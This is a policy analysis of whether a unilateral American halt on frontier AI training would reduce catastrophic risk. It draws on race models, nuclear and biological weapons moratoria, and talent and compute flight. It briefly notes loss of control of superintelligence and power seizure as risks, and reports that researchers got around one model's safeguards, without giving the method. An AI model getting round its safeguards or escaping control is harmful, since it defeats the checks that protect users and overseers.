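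There are exceptions. When skill matters little and hostility is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that took few risks.

The rule for the leader's safety level formalizes Amodei's plan to slow down without losing the lead. When hostility is 1, the leader can take every precaution only if it leads by at least one point, the most a rival could gain by skipping them all.

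Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that drops out, but their model implies that if one of two teams stops, the other takes every precaution and succeeds, because it no longer has any reason to skimp on safety. Suppose that capabilities are public, hostility is 0.5 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. Racing is worth 0.2 to the leader, because its AI has a 20% chance of working, while stopping and letting the rival win is worth 0.5, so the leader would do better to stop alone. If hostility were 1, stopping would be worth nothing and the leader would do better to keep racing.

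The argument for dropping out works only if competition is the sole reason developers are careless and the available precautions are good enough. Many supporters of a halt believe that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. If they are right, leaving the race to a single developer would not make superintelligence safe.

### When can a leader afford caution?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A higher score raises a state's chance of winning, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage matters. A state half a point ahead wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 10.

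More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from a small cut in safety. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, compared with private knowledge, public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster only in highly decisive races and lowers it in others.

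They give the atomic bomb as an example of how uncertainty about a rival can drive a race. The American government did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Good public measurements of the American lead in AI could be calming if the lead is large, but could make both sides less careful if it is small.

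#### The capable laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can wait before deploying a technology. Both learn about the technology over time, at speeds set by chance. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without danger. For both states, a disaster is worse than losing the race.

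A leader can be most cautious when the laggard is too weak to win even by skimping on safety, or when the two are not very hostile to each other. In either case, the laggard does not deploy anything risky unless it catches up, so the leader has less reason to rush.

A hostile laggard that is not far behind is more dangerous. It has a reasonable chance of winning, but only if it gambles on technology it does not fully understand. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a safer version, so it becomes more careful. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

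China resembles the capable laggard, since its best AI systems are only months behind and its relations with the United States are tense. If the formal model is right, an American halt that let China catch up might make a disaster less likely and a Chinese victory more likely. But in the formal model, a state that catches up gains understanding along with power. A company that catches up through distillation may copy what an AI system can do without learning how to control it. If so, the company would have no reason to become more careful.

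Stafford and his co-authors would rather reduce hostility, which in their model never lowers the risk and often raises it. They do not recommend helping laggards as a general policy. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could develop AI safely or choose a faster, unsafe option with a higher payoff. They often chose the unsafe option, even when the risk to themselves could reach 90%. Governments have advisers and more time to think, so they may behave differently.

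#### When a safety advance raises the risk

Safety research can also make a race more dangerous, because states may deploy a somewhat safer technology when they would otherwise have waited. In one of Stafford's examples, hostility is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back while the gap lasts. If research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both deploy at once. A disaster somewhere in the race then becomes more likely, even though each use is safer. A much larger improvement would make the race safer.

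This matters for a halt because its supporters want to use the time for safety research. A short halt might produce safety methods good enough to tempt a rival into deploying its best model but not good enough to make that model safe. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until those results would reduce the risk substantially. They also acknowledge that very hostile states may already be willing to deploy their most powerful systems, in which case any safety improvement helps.

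### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two beliefs of race supporters for the sake of argument and try to show that these beliefs make a race self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, know this, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman see three dangers in such a race.

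The first is war. If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has good reason to stop the project before it succeeds, for example by attacking data centres or chip factories. It might also steal the technology to keep up, so better security against theft would make an attack more attractive. The United States could avoid war only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win. If China did not understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race, and a huge project would be hard to hide. China would expect to win only if it were close behind, and then the United States would have no time for caution.

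The second danger is losing control of an AI that could defeat every army, which would be catastrophic. Such an AI would probably have to improve very fast, since rivals could match a gradual advance. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it, and competition shortens that time further.

The last danger comes from winning the race. Whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could use the system to seize power and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

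Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer that both hold back. In their example, each state gets 10 if both halt, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it halts alone. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two values, which would contradict the text.) With those numbers, a state should halt if it thinks the chance that the other will halt is greater than one in nine. Even verification that is far from perfect could therefore give both states enough confidence to halt.

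This argument supports stopping together. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a state would not stop alone. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that just as bad as losing control. Going ahead carries half the risk, so a government concerned only with national survival would go ahead.

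The example leaves out the danger of war. If going ahead brought a separate 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 24%, and holding back would be safer even without an agreement. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on how large the dangers are. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

#### The main objection

The most serious objection is that two governments could accept both beliefs and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. If China thought it had only a 2% chance of losing control and could finish before anyone attacked, it might prefer racing alone to a joint halt, because winning would bring military dominance. Katzke and Futerman rule this out partly by assuming that governments seek security more than power. Someone who believes that Beijing wants to dominate the world will reject that assumption, and without it the trust dilemma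 no longer follows.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues show how much depends on the payoffs. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. There are four possible results, which depend mainly on the size of the lead and on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be:

- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, because a catastrophe would be far worse than losing.
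- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will race.
- **Preemption:** both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Katzke and Futerman's argument fits Trust, but the same kind of race can produce Preemption or Subversion if governments fear a catastrophe less. In Subversion, the outcome that opponents of an American halt warn about, the model shows that the leader is right to pause because it fears a catastrophe and is still likely to win. The pause works like a handicap, so a leader that is far enough ahead can pause and keep its lead. This kind of pause resembles a halt shorter than the American lead more than it resembles an open-ended ban.

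Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently seems to be little room for a stable joint pause. They expect more room as fear of AI grows, and cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that it is growing. But much of this evidence comes from Western scientists and the American public, so it is a poor guide to how Beijing sees the risk. Their paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

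### What happens when each side can respond?

The models described so far mostly treat a country as a single developer, and many let it choose only once. But a government can slow down a little, see what happens and change its mind. Some models do allow repeated choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds, and unsafe work is faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover the unsafe developer, which then earns nothing.

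In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that continually choose any speed between a complete stop and a full race. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than a company's top speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety researchers can handle, a disaster becomes possible, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

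If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. This is the clearest formal case for slowing down alone, although the leader later speeds up again.

The danger has to be greater to justify slowing down alone than together. A company that slows down loses some growth either way, but only if its rival also slows down does it suffer less from the rival's progress. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a rival's progress hurts a company half as much as its own progress helps. Slowing down alone then requires twice as much danger as slowing down together. If the rival's progress hurt three-quarters as much, slowing down alone would require four times as much danger.

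When the danger is moderate, the result depends on what the follower does after catching up. In another example, the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both then stay within safe limits. If the follower keeps racing instead, the slowdown fails, but the leader's payoff is only about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. A leader with a small advantage might therefore reasonably take the chance. The numbers are illustrative and include only lost profits. Including the harm to everyone else would strengthen the case for slowing down.

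Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. When the danger is moderate, two companies can keep to a safe pace only if new models become public quickly enough. A pause also does not remove the danger from models that are already too powerful. If safety research is far behind, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because waiting would take too long and would also be risky.

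In this model, faster safety research favours restraint because the leader has less time to wait. In Stafford's model, however, a safety advance can prompt a state to deploy something it had been holding back. Both effects could occur in practice, so a government planning a halt would need to know whether its safety research was likely to solve the problem or only make deployment more tempting.

A national halt would also stop several companies at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that an industry divided among more companies puts more of its resources into speed. Armstrong's model gives a similar result. If three of five teams were American and two were Chinese, an American halt would leave a two-team race, and with hostility at 1 the chance of disaster would fall from 60–67% to between 0 and 42%. But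 a Chinese team would then win, which at that level of hostility is as bad for Americans as a disaster. There may be many more than five teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, although few of them could afford to compete at the frontier today.

For the American debate, the models' most important omission is fast-following, in which the laggard advances by copying the leader. Stafford's laggard learns at the same rate whatever the leader does, and Fudenberg and Koh's follower can always move at full speed. If the United States halved its speed and China also fell to half speed because it had nothing to copy, slowing down alone would have the same effect as slowing down together. If China fell only to three-quarters speed, a rough extension of Fudenberg and Koh's example suggests that the danger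 needed to justify slowing down alone would be one and a half times that needed to justify slowing down together, instead of twice. This would hold only until China caught up.

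## What happened when a country gave up a weapon or a test first?

Countries that gave up a weapon or stopped nuclear testing before their rivals usually lost little, mainly because they could do without what they gave up. Their rivals reacted differently from case to case. The Soviet Union ended a shared test moratorium in 1961 with a series of huge explosions, and in the 1970s it secretly violated a treaty on biological weapons. The United States refused to join a Soviet test moratorium in the 1980s. In the 1990s the main nuclear powers all stopped testing.

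### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By the late 1950s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere had spread radioactive fallout around the world. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, cites an estimate that the tests caused 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone. In 1958 the American, British and Soviet governments began negotiating a ban on all tests, and late that year they stopped testing while they talked. They never agreed on how to verify a ban.

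On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed nuclear testing. The tests were easy to detect and included October explosions estimated at 30 and 50 megatons. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, but American tests in the Pacific did not begin until the following year. Soviet engineers had presumably prepared such a large series while their diplomats were still negotiating, which gave the Soviet Union a head start of some months.

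The Americans were partly prepared. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium. On 8 August, more than three weeks before the Soviet tests, the White House asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to resume testing, according to a document list in the State Department's *August 1961*.

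The episode did lasting damage to trust. The State Department's *October 1961* shows that the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, opposed another "uncontrolled moratorium" that month. More than 20 years later, officials in the Reagan administration still remembered the episode and were determined "never to be taken in again". *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, takes that phrase from the memoirs of Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow.

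### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defences such as vaccines. He apparently did not discuss the decision with Moscow first. The programme had succeeded after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. But Nixon's scientific advisers thought germs acted too slowly and unpredictably to be much use in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

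At first, the Soviet Union seemed to follow Nixon's lead. Moscow had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but dropped that demand in 1971. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Their negotiators had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the original British draft.

At the end of 1971, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Part of it belonged to Biopreparat, which was civilian only in name. Western governments got an inside account in October 1989, almost 18 years after the expansion began, when the director of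 a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, and Russia admitted it only in 1992.

Nixon's decision did not cause the Soviet programme, which dated from 1928, but American intelligence may have made the situation worse. Until mid-1971, a double agent working for the Americans told Moscow that the United States was still secretly developing germ weapons. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which suggests that this lie may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax work. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, that the lie had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the lie influenced which germs the Soviet Union developed but not whether it cheated.

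The United States lost little militarily. It kept its nuclear deterrent, and Soviet biological weapons could not reach the US mainland, apart from Alaska. But America's European allies were within range and faced a growing danger that their governments could not measure.

### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times. In April 1986, after two American tests, the Soviet Union said it was free to resume testing (Los Angeles Times, *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*), but it renewed the moratorium in May without having tested. The halt lasted 19 months, until the United States tested again in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during that time.

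The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a moratorium and partly because it was developing new nuclear weapons and a missile defence system. Reagan also told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests, so a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. Gorbachev had written to him only a day before announcing the moratorium on television, which made the offer look like propaganda. Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada.

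The Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986) is a declassified memo in which five Soviet officials told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the moratorium had been politically valuable but that continuing it "might cause harm to our security". They proposed waiting for the first American test of 1987 and then testing at about the same rate as before the moratorium. This suggests that the halt had not badly damaged Soviet weapons development, because otherwise they would probably have wanted to make up the missed tests.

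Ten days later, the Soviet government publicly warned, more strongly, of "grave damage" to its security. It also said that the United States had conducted 24 tests during the moratorium, four of them unannounced, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). If the count was right, the Soviet Union could detect at least some tests that the United States did not disclose.

The Soviet Union later gained American cooperation on limiting nuclear tests. Experts from the two countries met six times in 1986 and 1987 to discuss testing, and in 1988 their governments ran a joint verification experiment. Two older treaties limiting the size of nuclear explosions finally came into force in 1990. Bidgood and Revill think the Soviet moratorium helped bring this about, but it is hard to say how much, because relations between the two countries were improving for other reasons.

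### The American test moratorium of 1992

The American moratorium of 1992 had the best outcome, but the United States did not go first. Gorbachev announced another Soviet moratorium on 5 October 1991, after protests in Kazakhstan had forced Moscow to close a major test site. Members of Congress responded by introducing a bill for an American moratorium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) reports that President Mitterrand of France also stopped testing before the American bill became law, apparently surprising his military.

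The Bush administration opposed the bill. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called it "irresponsible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*, and opponents argued that the country needed tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable. Bush signed it anyway as part of a larger spending law on 2 October 1992, nine days after the last American test.

The U.S. law stopped testing in stages, imposing a nine-month halt and then allowing up to 15 tests before a complete stop on 30 September 1996. Arms Control Today's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) explains that the complete stop depended on other countries having stopped too. The ban would also end if a foreign state tested after that date, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Some foreign states have tested since, but the United States has not.

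Russia extended its moratorium within two weeks of the law. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that President Yeltsin had wanted a mutual halt partly because Russia could hardly afford tests. China kept testing until July 1996, and France carried out a last series in 1995 and 1996. In September 1996, President Clinton and 65 other national leaders signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since then, although the US Senate has never ratified the treaty.

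*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022) credits the American law with prompting other countries to stop nuclear testing. This overstates the law's effect on Russia, because Moscow had stopped a year earlier. The law did help make temporary pauses permanent. The United States also gave up little, because it had already conducted more than 1,030 tests, more than all other countries combined, according to The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*.

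### The missile gap

A country can also make the opposite mistake and speed up to match a lead its rival does not have. After Soviet successes with rockets and satellites in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. John F. Kennedy took up this "missile gap" during his 1958 Senate campaign. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop claimed that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963 and the United States only 130.

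American intelligence agencies' estimates for mid-1961 differed widely. The table shows those estimates, from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), alongside later figures.

| Figure | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Earlier Air Force estimate | 200 |
| Earlier CIA estimate | 150 |
| Earlier Army and Navy estimate | 50 |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
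| Actual number | 4 |

The actual number comes from Military Wiki, a weak source, but the history site Weapons and Warfare also describes the revised estimate as too high. The exact figure matters little here, since even 25 missiles would have been an eighth of what the Air Force had expected.

The agencies had too little information until late 1961, when spies, intercepted communications and photographs provided more, according to the CIA (1975). Soviet propaganda had encouraged the exaggeration. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argued that the agencies' estimates contributed to the panic but did not cause it, and also blamed people who compared estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The CIA was defending its own record, but the comparison was misleading because it treated a forecast as a count.

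The false alarm influenced American policy. According to Gresham, a popular historian, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had to rely on inflated estimates when deciding how many missiles to build, and the Air Force's bomber and missile command wanted about 10,000, ten times as many as the country eventually built. The Soviet force then grew as well. By mid-1964 American intelligence put it at 205 to 235 launchers, in an estimate published by the State Department. The American build-up may have encouraged this growth, as the security dilemma would predict, but the Soviet Union might have built the missiles anyway.

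Warnings that China will overtake the United States in AI are also forecasts. Outsiders can check the present gap much more easily than anyone could count Soviet missiles, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. A mistaken estimate like the missile gap would therefore more likely concern unreleased or future models.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Halt | Value of what the country stopped | Could a rival cheat unseen? | Ease of resuming | Offer to the rival |
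|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, 1958–1961 | High | Not with large tests in the atmosphere | Easy | Negotiations on a full ban |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Yes, for many years | Hard once the stocks and factories were gone | Support for a British draft treaty |
| Soviet tests, 1985–1987 | Moderate | Only with difficulty | Easy | A joint moratorium |
| American tests, 1992 | Low after more than 1,000 tests | Only with difficulty | Easy at first, harder after 1996 | A treaty by 1996 |

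The value of the weapon seems to matter most. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral restraint works better once weapons development has levelled off. In September 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces, President Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for Moscow. Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later, in the same speech as his test moratorium. In 1985, the United States was in the middle of a weapons programme and refused to stop. But governments rarely give up a weapon they badly want, so there is little evidence about what happens when they do.

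Detection limited the damage from cheating but did not prevent it. Kennedy learned of the first Soviet test in 1961 almost at once and could respond within days. The United States could not respond to the Soviet germ programme in the same way because it did not know its size.

A country that can resume quickly is better protected when it stops, but its promise to stop is less convincing. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a rival to follow them to take steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. The 1992 law was a compromise that phased out testing but allowed it to resume if another country tested. Senator Sanders's proposed data-centre moratorium has no such automatic exception.

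All four halts came with an offer, so an offer alone is not enough. The way a leader presents the offer may help. In 1991 Bush had a diplomat brief Gorbachev, then telephoned him before announcing the decision on television. But the two men already trusted each other, so nobody can tell how much difference the phone call made. An American president who halted AI training today would be dealing with a much more suspicious government in Beijing.

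### Is AI like a bomb or a germ weapon?

A halt on training frontier AI would resemble the test moratoria in that they stopped countries from testing new weapons but let them keep the ones they had, and a halt would leave existing models in use. Nixon's stated reason for giving up germ weapons, that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", also resembles the case for an AI halt. The same danger did not deter Soviet leaders, though, so even a well-founded American fear of AI might not persuade Beijing to stop.

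The comparison also helps explain why China might refuse a joint halt. A freeze favours whoever is ahead. Reagan objected to a mutual test ban because he thought the United States still had to catch up, and Chinese leaders could object to a halt on AI research for the same reason.

But frontier AI is far from levelling off, and nothing else could replace it the way nuclear weapons replaced biological ones. Arms cuts also saved money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's 1991 measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. A halt on AI would instead cost companies sales and investment. It would also deprive hospitals, banks and schools of better models, because they use the same general-purpose models as armies. In this respect AI is closer to civilian fields of research than to weapons.

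Private ownership of AI makes a halt harder to impose. Nixon could order the Defense Department to dispose of its biological weapons. A president who wanted to stop AI training would have to bind companies that can lobby Congress and go to court. But private competition makes progress more visible. A Chinese company that wants customers has to show them its models, while Biopreparat had good reason to hide its work. Frontier training also needs large data centres, which may be easier to find than a germ laboratory, although it is harder to tell from outside what the computers are doing.

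The germ weapons case also suggests that Chinese developers might not slow down if they had no new American models to copy. The Soviet programme, too, followed the American lead. Leitenberg found that almost all its research after 1972 followed directions already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons. Yet Soviet scientists carried on for two decades after the Americans stopped, using new genetic techniques.

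Soviet scientists made slower progress on biological weapons than the size of their programme might suggest. In 1990 the Soviet stockpiles still contained no genetically modified germs. This could mean that a follower struggles to turn research into better weapons without a leader to copy, but a secret state programme is a poor guide to how quickly Chinese companies would improve their models while competing for customers.

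## Would AI researchers, companies and computing move abroad?

Some researchers and companies would probably leave the United States during a long halt. Most would have better options than China, where pay is lower and chips are scarce, as long as friendly countries still allowed the work. Computing could move sooner than people, because a company can rent chips abroad while its staff stay at home. American law already applies to chips around the world, but it gives the government much less control over trained models and over people who take jobs in other countries.

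### Researchers

The best evidence on who leaves concerns Chinese scientists in the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started with 675 researchers whose papers the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2019. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and worked or studied at an American institution. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

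They stayed through difficult years. American officials delayed visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether, and prosecutors brought prominent cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. Even so, the share who stayed was close to the earlier norm. Through 2018, about nine in ten Chinese nationals who finished an AI doctorate in the United States stayed at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*

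The figure of 87 is a better measure of who people work for than of where they live, because Sheehan and Zhuang classed institutions by the location of their headquarters. Someone in an American company's Beijing or London office would count as having stayed. The ten who moved to Chinese institutions were unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, including Yang Zhilin, who started Moonshot. Two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

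#### Would they stay if their work were banned?

All this happened while the United States was the best place in the world to do frontier research. According to Qian, American laboratories offer plenty of compute, exposure to frontier work, and about eight times the pay of Chinese laboratories. A halt would end frontier training and free up the compute used for it. Pay might stay high for a while, because companies could keep selling their existing models.

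A halt with a compute threshold would barely affect many of the 87. Forty are professors and six are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and universities rarely train models near the frontier. The other 41 work for companies. If 20 of those 41 left, 67 of the original 100 would remain at American institutions. But the 20 might include most of those with recent experience of frontier training, so the loss could be out of proportion to their number.

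China would have trouble making full use of researchers who moved there. Its companies could raise salaries for a few stars, but they could not quickly provide as many chips as American laboratories do. Qian thinks that even if a brain drain happened, it would not change progress at the frontier before a slowdown ended. Yang's company, Moonshot, took from 2023 to 2026 to top a major coding leaderboard, which supports her view for short halts. But someone who joined an established Chinese laboratory could help it much sooner, especially by bringing unpublished methods. An open-ended halt might also last long enough for new companies to succeed.

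Researchers from other countries could leave too. Only 31% of the researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample had taken their first degree in the United States. Another 27% had taken it in China, 11% in Europe and 11% in India. Many of these people could go home without a visa and start a new job within a few months.

Some foreign researchers might have to leave the United States if a halt led companies to dismiss them. A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled foreigners, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave. Congress could prevent these departures at little expense by letting the researchers stay until the halt ended.

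#### The people who never arrive

A long halt would probably hurt recruitment more than retention. Counts of departing researchers leave out students who chose another country in the first place. From 2019 to 2022, the share of sampled NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more Chinese researchers are staying in China from the start.

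That trend began without a halt. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* attributes it to American policies that alienate Chinese scientists and restrict their entry. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so a drop in arrivals would affect the country even if everyone already there stayed.

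### Companies, and their threats to leave

Technology companies have often warned that regulation would drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and later that year the company announced an office in Dublin. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation, but kept offering its other products there.

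OpenAI also argued in 2024 that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, could make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so this prediction was never tested. California adopted a milder safety law the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

This record is a good reason to be sceptical of threats, but weak evidence about a halt. The European rules apply to companies that sell in Europe, wherever they train their models, so moving a laboratory would not avoid them. A halt would ban a laboratory's main work in one country and leave it legal in others, which would give a company far more to gain by moving.

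American companies could shift frontier work to foreign branches within months without moving their headquarters, because Google DeepMind is already based in London and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Moving a whole company would take longer and cost more, since most of the staff, investors and largest customers would still be in the United States. If American law also banned the release of new frontier models, as the Casar and Sanders bill would during its pause, a company that trained one abroad could not sell it in its biggest market.

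American investors can move money abroad within a day, but the law limits where they can invest it. A Treasury rule of January 2025 barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the Casar and Sanders bill. The rule did not cover investment in Britain, Japan or the Gulf. If a halt left such investment open, Americans could fund the same research abroad that the halt was meant to stop.

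### Models, chips and data centres

A trained model is a set of files, so a company could copy it to a data centre abroad within hours or days, and a foreign branch could then train it further. Because a later rule could not bring the copies back, any restriction on moving models would have to take effect on the first day of a halt, or even before Congress finished debating it.

Chips are much harder to move. The owner has to take a cluster apart, ship it and find a building with enough power and cooling. It is easier to rent chips that are already abroad, as Chinese developers have done in Malaysia and Singapore.

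An American company could do the same during a halt. The November 2026 chip rule may have made this easier, because Southeast Asian data centres that lost Chinese customers have spare capacity to rent. But a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, and few sites outside the United States and China probably have that many free. A halt that covered only data centres in the United States would give companies a reason to look for such sites.

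Limits on new data centres tend to push construction to the nearest place that allows it. Singapore largely stopped approving them between 2019 and 2022, and developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, which became one of Asia's busiest data-centre markets. When Tucson's city council turned down a large data-centre project in August 2025, the developer still planned to build outside the city limits. A national moratorium would leave no neighbouring county to build in, so more projects would go abroad or wait.

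The Gulf states are an obvious destination because they have money and energy and can approve large sites quickly. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners, including the Emirati company G42, announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. Even with a willing government and rich investors, they expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready only in 2026, at least seven months later. New construction would do little to help a company avoid a six-month halt, but it could help during a moratorium of several years.

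### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government used export law to cut foreigners off from two AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

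Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration that had worried the government. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the government's order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

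The Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June. It let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic improved its safeguards and agreed to work more closely with the government on future releases. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

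The order lasted only eighteen days, too short to show whether researchers would emigrate, and it stopped people from using models, not from training them. But it did show that a rule based on nationality can restrict the people a country most needs to keep. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that controlling foreign employees' access to a model's parameters could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix its security problems. He thinks such controls would, in the long run, make it very difficult for American laboratories to hire foreign talent. A halt that applied equally to everyone would not give foreign researchers this extra reason to leave.

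#### Was it an export at all?

The order relied on an unusual reading of export law. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter, without public consultation.

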